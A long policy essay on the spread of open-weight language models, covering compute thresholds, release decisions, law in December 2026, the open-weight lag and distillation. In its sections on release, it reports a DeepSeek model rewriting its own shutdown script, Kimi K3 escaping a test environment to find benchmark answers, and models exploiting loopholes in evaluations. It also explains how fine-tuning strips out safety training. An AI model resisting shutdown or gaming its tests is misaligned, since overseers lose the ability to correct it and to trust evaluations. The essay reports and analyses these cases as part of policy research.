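A government can require developers to report, or seek permission for, any training run that exceeds a set number of operations. Compute is a convenient measure because developers can calculate it before a run starts and few projects reach the highest levels. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Enforcement depends largely on what developers and cloud firms report, since a data centre that is training a model looks much like any other.

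The bigger difficulty is that training becomes more efficient. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two consequences: an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

Suppose a startup can afford 10^22 FLOP and a leading laboratory 10^25, and a better method then triples what each operation achieves. The startup can now build a model that used to take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the laboratory can build one that used to take 3 × 10^25. The startup can build more capable models than before, but the laboratory still has a thousand times as much effective compute. Large investors therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers reach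 them later.

A fixed limit on compute cannot contain a fixed capability for long. Imagine that in May 2020 a government had banned unlicensed training runs of GPT-3's size or larger, and that the compute needed to match GPT-3 then fell threefold every year. After four years a developer would need only

3.15 × 10^23 / 3^4 ≈ 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP

One rented machine with eight H100s could do that in two weeks at 40% utilisation. At $24 an hour, the rental would cost about $8,000, and no cloud firm would notice anything unusual.

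The result is sensitive to the rate, so the table repeats the calculation with Ho and colleagues' estimates and with the rate implied by LLaMA-13B, which came 33 months after GPT-3 and needed a quarter as much compute.

| Rate | Fall per year | Compute to match GPT-3 after four years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 3.0 times | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 times | 4.9 × 10^21 |
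| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 4.1 × 10^20 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 2.9 × 10^22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1.7 times | 4.1 × 10^22 |

A threefold yearly fall in the compute required is close to the central estimate but probably too fast for GPT-3, because Ho and colleagues' figures include the earlier gain from the move to the Transformer. Karpathy's 2026 figures also suggest a slower rate, since the cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year over seven years. Part of that came from cheaper chips, so the compute required must have fallen more slowly. If the threefold rate had held until December 2026, matching GPT-3 would take 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is hard to believe, because it is less than three times the most compute that Karpathy's run could have used just to beat GPT-2.

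Even at the slow rates, a fixed limit on training compute stops working within a few years. LLaMA-13B took 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so a limit of 10^23 set in 2020 and never lowered would not have applied to it. Meta could have built it without permission by February 2023, only eight months after YaLM-100B appeared. A government could lower the limit every year, but it would soon have to license student projects as well.

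Compute thresholds are better suited to giving early warning than to containing a particular capability. The largest investors usually reach new capabilities first, so a government can use a threshold near the size of the largest current training runs to identify which developers to examine, and can prepare defences before others catch up. This threshold has to rise as training runs grow, whereas one meant to contain a particular capability has to fall.

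### The decision to publish

Withholding the weights is the easiest way to interrupt the spread of a finished model. The developer needs nobody's cooperation and can still sell access, though it gives up whatever it would have gained from openness. Withholding stops working as soon as another developer publishes an equivalent model.

Developers can also release a model in steps. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer limits access to vetted researchers, offers the model through an API, or opens access gradually. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Z.AI followed a gradual plan with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then a wider group got access, including through an API,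 and Z.AI released the full weights last.

DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires one approval for a model's online service and another for the release of its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a Concordia AI evaluation that shows why the two decisions differ. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. The filters run on the provider's servers, so people who download the weights can run the model without any.

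For the same reason, Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to set lower danger thresholds than developers of closed ones. They also think evaluators should test the most dangerous version a skilled attacker could produce from the weights, rather than the version the developer releases.

DeepSeek plans to compare each candidate for release with the best model already available for download and with the leading closed models. Such comparisons are reasonable, since publishing a model no better than what everyone already has adds little danger. But small increases compound when many developers use this method in turn. If each release is 5% more capable than the best open model before it, ten releases raise capability by 63%, although no single step looks large. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

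### Why nobody can recall copied weights

Weights are an ordinary file. Every copy is as good as the original, works without an internet connection and sends nothing back to its developer, so nobody has a list of the people who own one. To recall a model, a government would have to find and delete every copy, because a single survivor is enough to replace all the others. Suppose 10,000 people have the file and the authorities have a 99.9% chance of destroying each copy. The chance that they get all of them is

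0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. Popular models such as Llama have probably reached far more people than that.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The order worked because customers reached the models only through servers that Anthropic could switch off. The same order to Meta would not have stopped people from using LLaMA, because they already had copies of its weights.

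Websites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope host most published weights and can delete a file or ask users to identify themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face alone. Hosting sites can deter casual users who would not look elsewhere, though this causes honest users some inconvenience. They cannot stop a determined person from using BitTorrent, as the LLaMA leak showed. Hosting sites also have trouble enforcing a developer's conditions. Tse and colleagues cite research that found restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

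Once users download a model, they control it. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but to enforce it the developer has to discover a breach and then find someone to sue. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

Technical safeguards do not last much longer. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on a small number of harmful examples undoes this. "Unlearning", which is supposed to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, often only hides it. Tse and colleagues report that attackers have recovered such knowledge by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Most users lack the skill for this, but one competent team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

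Some researchers are working on weights that run only on chips holding a secret key, but nobody has made this work for a frontier model. Without that, governments can still punish the harm itself and make it harder to cause. For example, companies that synthesise DNA can screen their orders, and email providers can block phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. These defences work equally well against closed models and stolen weights.

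### The law in December 2026

No general law in the European Union, the United States or China forbids developers from publishing a language model's weights, but all three have rules that affect the decision to publish.

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's 10^23 FLOP indicator for this category applies to models that can generate text, speech, images or video. Article 53 exempts open-source providers from most of the documentation required of others, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the weights under a free licence. The guidelines exclude licences that require some users to buy a separate commercial licence, which seems to rule out the terms of Meta's Muse Spark Open.

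The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. GPT-3 was trained with about 1/32 of that compute, and even Falcon-180B with less than half. LLaMA-13B also falls below the 10^23 indicator. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, matching a model now at the 10^25 line would take only 10^23 FLOP after about four years.

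Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Once the weights are published, the provider can only take down its own copy. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the Act acknowledges that providers can't monitor open models after release. Özcan and colleagues note that it therefore concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release.

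The United States has moved towards controlling the strongest models without passing a law to do so. Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not require licensing. But the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic the same month, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

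It is less clear whether the government could use these powers against open weights. American export rules generally do not apply to published technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but exempted open weights, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. A developer could also appeal to freedom of speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the US Constitution protects source code as speech, but nobody knows whether judges would treat weights the same way.

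China has gone furthest towards a formal rule on exporting AI models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad. The proposal leaves out anything already public through open-source release or academic papers.

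The effect on new open models depends on how the ministry treats their publication. Its spokesperson said that companies open-sourcing AI technology would get automatic licences almost as soon as they applied, according to 谢 and 黄's report for China's state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but serving foreign customers through an API would not, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported, because the weights stay in China. The draft bans the export of some technologies outright, including the use of AI to write malicious code.

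China's proposed export controls are milder than many people had expected. In July, policy analysts warned that regulation might soon change because models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.2 were catching up with the most advanced models (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). Later that month, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering controls on model weights and training data. But in October the government said that most AI technology could still be exported freely. The controls would target the highest-ranked models, according to *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (DIGITIMES, 2026).

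Even so, automatic licences would give Beijing a form of oversight it has lacked. Developers of the best models would have to notify the government before publishing, and officials could later start refusing some applications without creating a new system. This would suit the government, whose rules on generative AI, as Webster points out, call for equal emphasis on development and security.

### What each actor could achieve

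In December 2026, none of these actors can do anything about GPT-3-class weights that people have already downloaded. The last column of the table therefore covers stronger models that nobody has yet trained or released. The delays are rough judgements based on what happened between 2020 and 2023.

| Actor | Most it could have done about GPT-3-class weights from 2020 | Most it can do about unreleased models in 2026 |
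|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | OpenAI could have delayed rivals by about six months by publishing nothing | Keep its own models private |
| Leading laboratories together | Perhaps a year's delay, by also withholding methods and code | Agree on tests that a model must pass before release |
| Chip makers and cloud firms | Perhaps two years' delay or more | Slow the largest training runs |
| Hosting sites | Days or weeks of delay | Put off casual users |
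| United States | Several years' delay | Control American weights and slow training abroad |
| China | Stop Chinese releases | Cut off most new open weights near the frontier |
| European Union | Prevent or delay BLOOM | Set conditions for models on the European market |
| Treaty among states | Several years' delay | Limit the largest runs and releases everywhere |

The United States had by far the most power to stop the spread in 2020. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were all American, and so were NVIDIA and the largest cloud firms. Yandex, BigScience, Tsinghua and the institute in Abu Dhabi all trained on NVIDIA's chips, and the smallest of their clusters, BigScience's, had 384. If Washington had required a licence for clusters of 300 or more chips and for the release of large models, it could have stopped every open model of GPT-3's size that appeared up to September 2023. Developers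 could first have avoided the policy by using Huawei's chips, as PanGu-α's developers did. More efficient models would have undermined it soon afterwards, since a developer could have trained LLaMA-13B on about a hundred A100s in under three months.

This would have been a drastic policy for a model that had done no demonstrable harm. Companies that wanted chips for medical research or film effects would also have had to apply, and foreign customers would have had a strong reason to buy from Huawei.

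The leading laboratories acting together could have achieved more than OpenAI alone, since each published methods that the others and outsiders used. But a joint promise to withhold models carries legal risk, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to keep products off the market. The laboratories would also have had no power over the groups most eager to publish, such as EleutherAI, which did not belong to any organization they could expel it from.

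China's power to limit the spread has changed most. In 2020 it could only have restricted models from its own developers, and none of them had yet released one on GPT-3's scale for download. By 2026 Chinese companies were publishing most of the strongest open weights, so restrictions by the Chinese government would have more effect than restrictions by the US government. American and European developers would still publish their models, and people who had already downloaded Kimi or GLM would still have them.

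The European Union has few of the laboratories and makes few of the chips, but it has a large market. It can fine a company for offering a model there that breaks its rules, and a company with European customers will usually prefer to comply. A developer with no business in Europe has less to fear, and Europeans could still download its weights from a server elsewhere.

A treaty would solve a problem that defeats most other measures: a developer in one country can publish what another country forbids. States are not close to agreeing on one. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed the development of open-source AI, but the United States and Britain did not sign. Li describes a planned AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing as a sign that their rivalry is changing rather than easing. A treaty would also need inspectors who could recognise a large training run. This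 is feasible while such runs need tens of thousands of chips in one place, but as efficiency improves, training a model with a given capability takes fewer chips and becomes harder to detect.

The spread of models that nobody has yet released can still be stopped. Whoever has the weights or can deny access to the chips would have to act before the upload, and the number of people who must agree grows every year.

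### The dispute over conditional release

Supporters of open weights doubt that anyone should try to stop their release. Tse and colleagues list several benefits. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and some safety research is possible only with the weights. Hospitals and companies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and network defenders can adapt a model without asking a supplier. Open release also keeps a few firms and countries from controlling the technology. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) allows that these benefits may outweigh the additional risk.

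Özcan and colleagues do not reject those benefits, but they object to treating openness as a goal in itself. They propose a tiered system in which developers must show that a model is safe enough before they may publish it. At present, they point out, one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous to release. They also argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, because nobody systematically tracks misuse and the models keep improving.

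Both camps face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma: governments that act early may lock in useless rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. Testing does not fully resolve the dilemma, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model passes a misleading test, its developer can withdraw it later only if it is closed, so a tiered system depends more heavily on tests where mistakes are permanent.

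The middle tiers of access also differ in security. Weights given to approved users can leak, as LLaMA's did. Letting researchers use a model on the developer's own computers avoids this risk, but it is less convenient and leaves the developer in control of what they can study.

Another objection is that a large company can pay for red teams and outside audits, but a group like EleutherAI could not. Tse and colleagues would require only light checks for models well below the frontier. A model no better than GPT-3 would easily qualify for these in 2026, since anyone can already download models at least as capable.

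Z.AI helped write the framework it uses to judge its own releases, which matters because it has a commercial interest in publishing. The framework leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Concordia AI's result for DeepSeek casts some doubt on this, since the model interfered with its shutdown script more than three times as often without the provider's filters. One experiment is not conclusive, but it is a reason to include the risk.

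Conditional release can delay a dangerous model only if the developers most willing to publish take part. Z.AI and DeepSeek have at least adopted procedures, whereas Meta had announced none when it began sharing LLaMA. Most such commitments across the industry are voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues observe, so a company that falls behind its competitors can drop them before its next release.

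## Whether stronger models follow the same path

Outsiders waited 25 months for a model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 are far stronger than GPT-3 and cost more to train, yet the wait for comparable downloadable models has been much shorter. How much shorter depends on which tests researchers use and how they measure the wait.

### Counting the days

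The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and a downloadable model reaching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when the first closed model with an equal or higher score became publicly available to when the open model's weights were published. The scores come from the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis for comparing models over several years.

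Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on the index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, on 1 September. When Raschka counted again on 3 December, open models were 93 days behind, because nobody had published a better one in the 29 days since Kimi's release and the count still ran from 1 September.

The lag at release never changes, while the running lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Suppose each new leader among open models is 64 days behind at release and the next one appears 90 days later. The running lag then climbs from 64 days to 154 before it drops again, averaging 109. The lag at release better indicates how fast open developers catch up, and the running lag better indicates what the public lacks on an ordinary day. On 3 December, the best closed model, Claude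 Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The size of the gap also depends on which release date is used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 52 days behind when Moonshot began selling access to it, 12 days before it published the weights.

Most of the flagship open models that Raschka lists were two to six months behind at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

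### Other ways of measuring

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, based on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it reported an average of four months for the period since January. This is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the two averages cover different periods and Epoch had re-estimated its scores in between. OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from 144 to 147, while GPT-5 stayed at 150.

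Another method treats each benchmark separately. It sets thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, it gives a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. By this method, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

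Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history into three eras and use different tests for each, because developers work on a popular benchmark until it no longer separates their models. For each era, they measure how long open developers took to match the first leading closed model. In the first era that model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI began selling in March 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B passed it about 17 months later. The second era began with o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, and an open model caught up in 8.5 months. The third is the era of agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. Its first leading closed model was Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed in 4.8 months.

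Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era. Their conclusion rests on only three cases, and the choice of starting model affects the result. For example, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

| Measurement | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average lag on a combined index | 3 months |
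| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks, 2026 | Time between the first closed and first open model to pass each threshold | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks, 2026 | The same | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Days from an equal closed model to the release of the weights | 2 to 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match the first leader of each era | About 17, then 8.5, then 4.8 months |
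| GPT-3 | Time from the paper to the first freely downloadable model of its size | 25 months |

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much the measured lag behind a closed model depends on the tests used. Raschka's lag of 130 days, or about four months, runs from OpenAI's release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 to January 2025, when R1 had caught up on the Progress Index. Cloutier and colleagues also start from o1-preview, but on their tests R1 was still 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek did not close the gap until its updated version of May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

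### What benchmark scores leave out

Results on public and private tests probably differ because developers train their models on tasks that resemble the public tests, or fail to remove every test question from the training text. If developers of open models do this more, public tests overstate how well their models compare with closed ones. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 also escaped the testers' closed environment in August 2026 and found a benchmark's answers online.

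Other errors can make open models look further behind than they are. To keep their questions secret, several testers run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. The first model to pass a threshold may also have passed by luck, and closed models get more chances to do so because testers usually try more of them.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that interval it would be slightly worse than GPT-5 and more than eight months behind, while at the top it would be level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later. The scores of different models probably share some of their error, so the lag is less uncertain than this range suggests, but a difference of a month between two estimates means very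 little.

A lag of eight to ten months is therefore more plausible for difficult, unfamiliar work, and three to six months for tasks that public benchmarks cover. Both are well below GPT-3's 25 months. However, GPT-3 was an unusually large step, while most of the recent figures average over small ones. They also include only gaps that an open model has already closed, and nobody knows how long Fable 5.2 will go unmatched. The fairest comparison is with the first leader of each era, since those models were also large steps. The wait for an open model to match them still fell to about five months.

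### Why the wait became shorter

Developers today already believe that large language models are worth building, whereas Google and DeepMind still needed convincing in 2020. When a leading laboratory releases something new, its competitors immediately study it, work out the main advance and build their own version. There are also many more developers than in 2020, and some of the Chinese ones publish both their models' weights and detailed accounts of their methods.

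The lag also shortens when each new closed model is a smaller improvement on the last, because a follower can match a small improvement sooner than a large one, even if it works no faster than before. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, the leading closed developers released a new model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Part of the fall in the lag since GPT-3 therefore reflects more frequent releases by closed developers.

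Cheaper training has helped too. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 on its index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150 and took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. If it is right, Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. At $3 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed, the sum for Kimi K2.5 is

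5.8 × 10^24 / (0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 1.46 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 4.1 million chip-hours

or about $12 million. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final run was also $12 million. By this rough calculation, the price of a nearly leading model in early 2026 was about the same as the price of the leading model in 2020, and far more companies now have the money and the engineers.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of a strong one, called the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions and collects its answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. The developer then trains the student to produce the same text. The student therefore needs much less trial and error than the teacher did to learn to answer well.

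DeepSeek demonstrated the effect with its own models in January 2025. It trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of which it had produced with R1's help, and that model solved 73% of the problems on a hard high-school mathematics exam. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47%.

Distillation weakens the protection a developer gets from offering a model only through an API. Meta trained its copy of GPT-3 on ordinary text, but a competitor can now buy access to a closed model and train its own model on the answers without seeing the weights.

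American companies say that some Chinese developers have done this on a large scale, in breach of their terms of use. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later replied that it had not deliberately done so for R1, though its training text included some web pages written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Moonshot.

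DeepSeek's own distillation experiment used 800,000 examples, so 3.4 million exchanges could have taught Moonshot's models a good deal, while 150,000 would have been a modest supplement for DeepSeek. Neither amount could replace the first stage of training, which takes most of the chips and in which a model reads trillions of tokens. On the Kimi website, Moonshot credits the improvement in K3.1 Pro to much more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, across hundreds of kinds of task. Distillation can give such training a better starting point, but the training still requires chips and well-designed practice tasks.

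Outsiders can't determine how much distillation contributed, because they can't see the training data. The answer matters for forecasts. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling closed models, American companies could lengthen the lag by guarding their models better, but if distillation saves them only some weeks, better defences would change little.

### What could make it longer again

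The leading developers are spending more than most open developers can match. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since May 2025, which can pay for larger training runs. But money does not guarantee a lead. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, 86 times as much as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower.

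The measured lag is shorter than the real one because developers finish training models before they release them. After OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it took 218 days to release the model. Cloutier and colleagues consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released the related Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's count, Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days, but if Mythos was finished that early, Ergo was 289 days behind Anthropic's private model. Open developers also hold models back while they test them, so the real lag is probably shorter than 289 days.

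If the leading developers kept their best models private for longer, the measured lag could shrink while the real gap grew, because the count starts only when a closed model becomes available. They could also use a private model to train the next one, while competitors would have no access to it.

Closed developers may learn more from their customers than open ones do. Anthropic can see where its coding agent fails and train the next model on similar problems, as far as its customer agreements allow. When Moonshot publishes weights, other companies run the model, so Moonshot learns much less about how people use it. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026.

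Closed developers can also make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, looking for accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions, and hiding the model's reasoning. OpenAI has shown users only a summary of its models' reasoning since o1-preview. These measures can't stop a competitor from collecting final answers, since customers need those.

### Gaps that close and gaps that don't

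Theory suggests that open models will catch up completely at some tasks and fall further behind at others. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leading developer that spends exponentially more on training each year with a smaller one whose budget stays fixed. Better chips and methods help both, but the leader's effective compute grows faster. For a measure of performance P, they ask whether the gap

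P(b^t × C) − P(a^t × C)

shrinks to zero as the number of years, t, increases. C is the compute both developers start with, b is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year, and a is the smaller factor for its follower.

If the measure has a ceiling, as a test scored out of 100 does, the gap eventually closes because neither developer can go past the ceiling. If it has no ceiling and grows in a regular way, the gap closes only if performance rises more slowly than log log C, which is itself extremely slow. The logarithm of each developer's compute grows in proportion to t, so taking the logarithm again leaves a constant difference between them. The leader therefore keeps its advantage on any measure that rises at that rate or faster.

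The same results can show either pattern. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under DeepMind's scaling law, a developer needs roughly 90 times the compute to halve a model's error rate on a test. Suppose a leading developer and a follower both start with an error rate of 10%, and their effective compute grows at invented rates of twelvefold a year for the leader and threefold for the follower.

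| Years | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Difference in accuracy | Follower's errors for each of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | None | 1 |
| 5 | 4.3% | 1.5% | 2.8 points | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.22% | 1.6 points | 8.5 |
| 20 | 0.34% | 0.005% | 0.3 points | 71 |

After ten years, the follower's model is right 98.2% of the time and the leader's 99.8%. A customer who checks every answer would hardly notice the difference, so open models have almost caught up for that use. They are further behind than ever on tasks that take 100 steps in a row without a mistake, which the follower's model would complete 16% of the time and the leader's 80%.

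This helps to explain why the claim of inevitability is stronger for GPT-3 than for today's best models. GPT-3's level of ability is fixed, so it gets easier to reach over time. Better prose adds little to a spam message that already fools its reader. But attackers looking for flaws in software need to find them before the defenders do, so being months behind may matter however good their model is.

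The theory describes the very long run and is of little use for predicting the next two years. It also assumes that the follower's budget never grows, which is too pessimistic for Meta, Amazon or even Moonshot. And it concerns only what a developer can build, while an open release also requires someone to decide to publish the model.

### Publishing a model with something left out

Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the best closed models in some kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scores 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The Kimi website describes a project in which the model built a simulator of human walking and repeatedly corrected its own controller. The simulated figure at first collapsed within seconds, but after the corrections it could walk for 11.2 seconds.

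The model is much less accessible than the GPT-3 equivalents that hobbyists ran on laptops in 2023. It has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes and fill 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Anyone may download the model, but most people will use it through a company that can afford the hardware.

Moonshot also limited the model's hacking ability. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) linked the decision to growing fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Constantin, Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. It then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

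| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, already open | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also put the released model just below DeepSeek's. Moonshot said it wanted this because the full version would have set a new record for open weights. But the released model kept five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. This is not surprising, because exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as finding and fixing one, and Moonshot had trained the model heavily on programming. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, so removing material from the later training could not erase abilities K3 already had.

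Someone with enough chips and suitable data could probably train the missing ability back in. That takes more skill and money than downloading a file, so removing the ability should delay some attackers. The open-weight lag can also differ between abilities, since a developer can publish a model that is two months behind at programming and further behind at hacking. The claim of inevitability leaves out this option because it is framed as if release were all or nothing.

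### Cottier's forecasts

Cottier ended his 2022 study with forecasts, most of which can now be checked. He was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less on average than before, and they have. Anyone could calculate GPT-3's training compute from its paper, but Epoch AI has no estimate of training compute for most recent closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It has fairly confident estimates for many Chinese open models. Google and OpenAI do publish the weights of smaller models, which makes the average harder to judge, but the forecast was clearly right for their best models. According to Rethink Priorities, Cottier was also 65% confident that Google would publish fewer of its best language models, and Google has kept every leading Gemini model private.

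Cottier's forecast of how many developers would follow was probably too low. About ten had built GPT-3-like models by August 2022. He guessed that a threefold fall in cost would enable ten times as many developers to build one, or about 100 more by August 2024, and then cut this to 20 because skilled engineers were scarce. Under the corrected version of DeepMind's scaling law, the fall in cost was only about 1.6-fold.

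Even so, newcomers were plentiful. The models that Epoch AI lists include ones above 10^23 FLOP from Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, 01.AI and Alibaba, all released in those two years, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute makes six. The formula C ≈ 6ND adds at least three more:

| Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 |
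| Baichuan | 13 billion | 2.6 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| MosaicML | 30 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |

These nine are a minimum, though some of the closed models may not be dense networks, which Cottier's definition requires. Epoch had found 201 models above the threshold by 2025. If their developers had trained fewer than about seven each on average, more than 30 developers were involved.

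Cottier's forecast that the reaction against secrecy would last until at least the end of 2027 looks right so far, but the reasons for publishing have changed. He imagined a rich developer releasing a model to help researchers who could not get access, as Meta did with OPT-175B. The companies that now release the strongest open-weight models mostly want customers, attention or influence over the market, and they might have released them even if OpenAI had never kept a model private.

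His largest error was about how far ahead the leading developers would stay. He expected them to remain more than two years ahead of most others in their ability to build the best model of the day. He gave a 70% chance that at least one developer willing to publish would stay within a year of them, and suggested Meta as a candidate. Several such developers have stayed within a year at the same time, most of them Chinese companies that his study did not mention.
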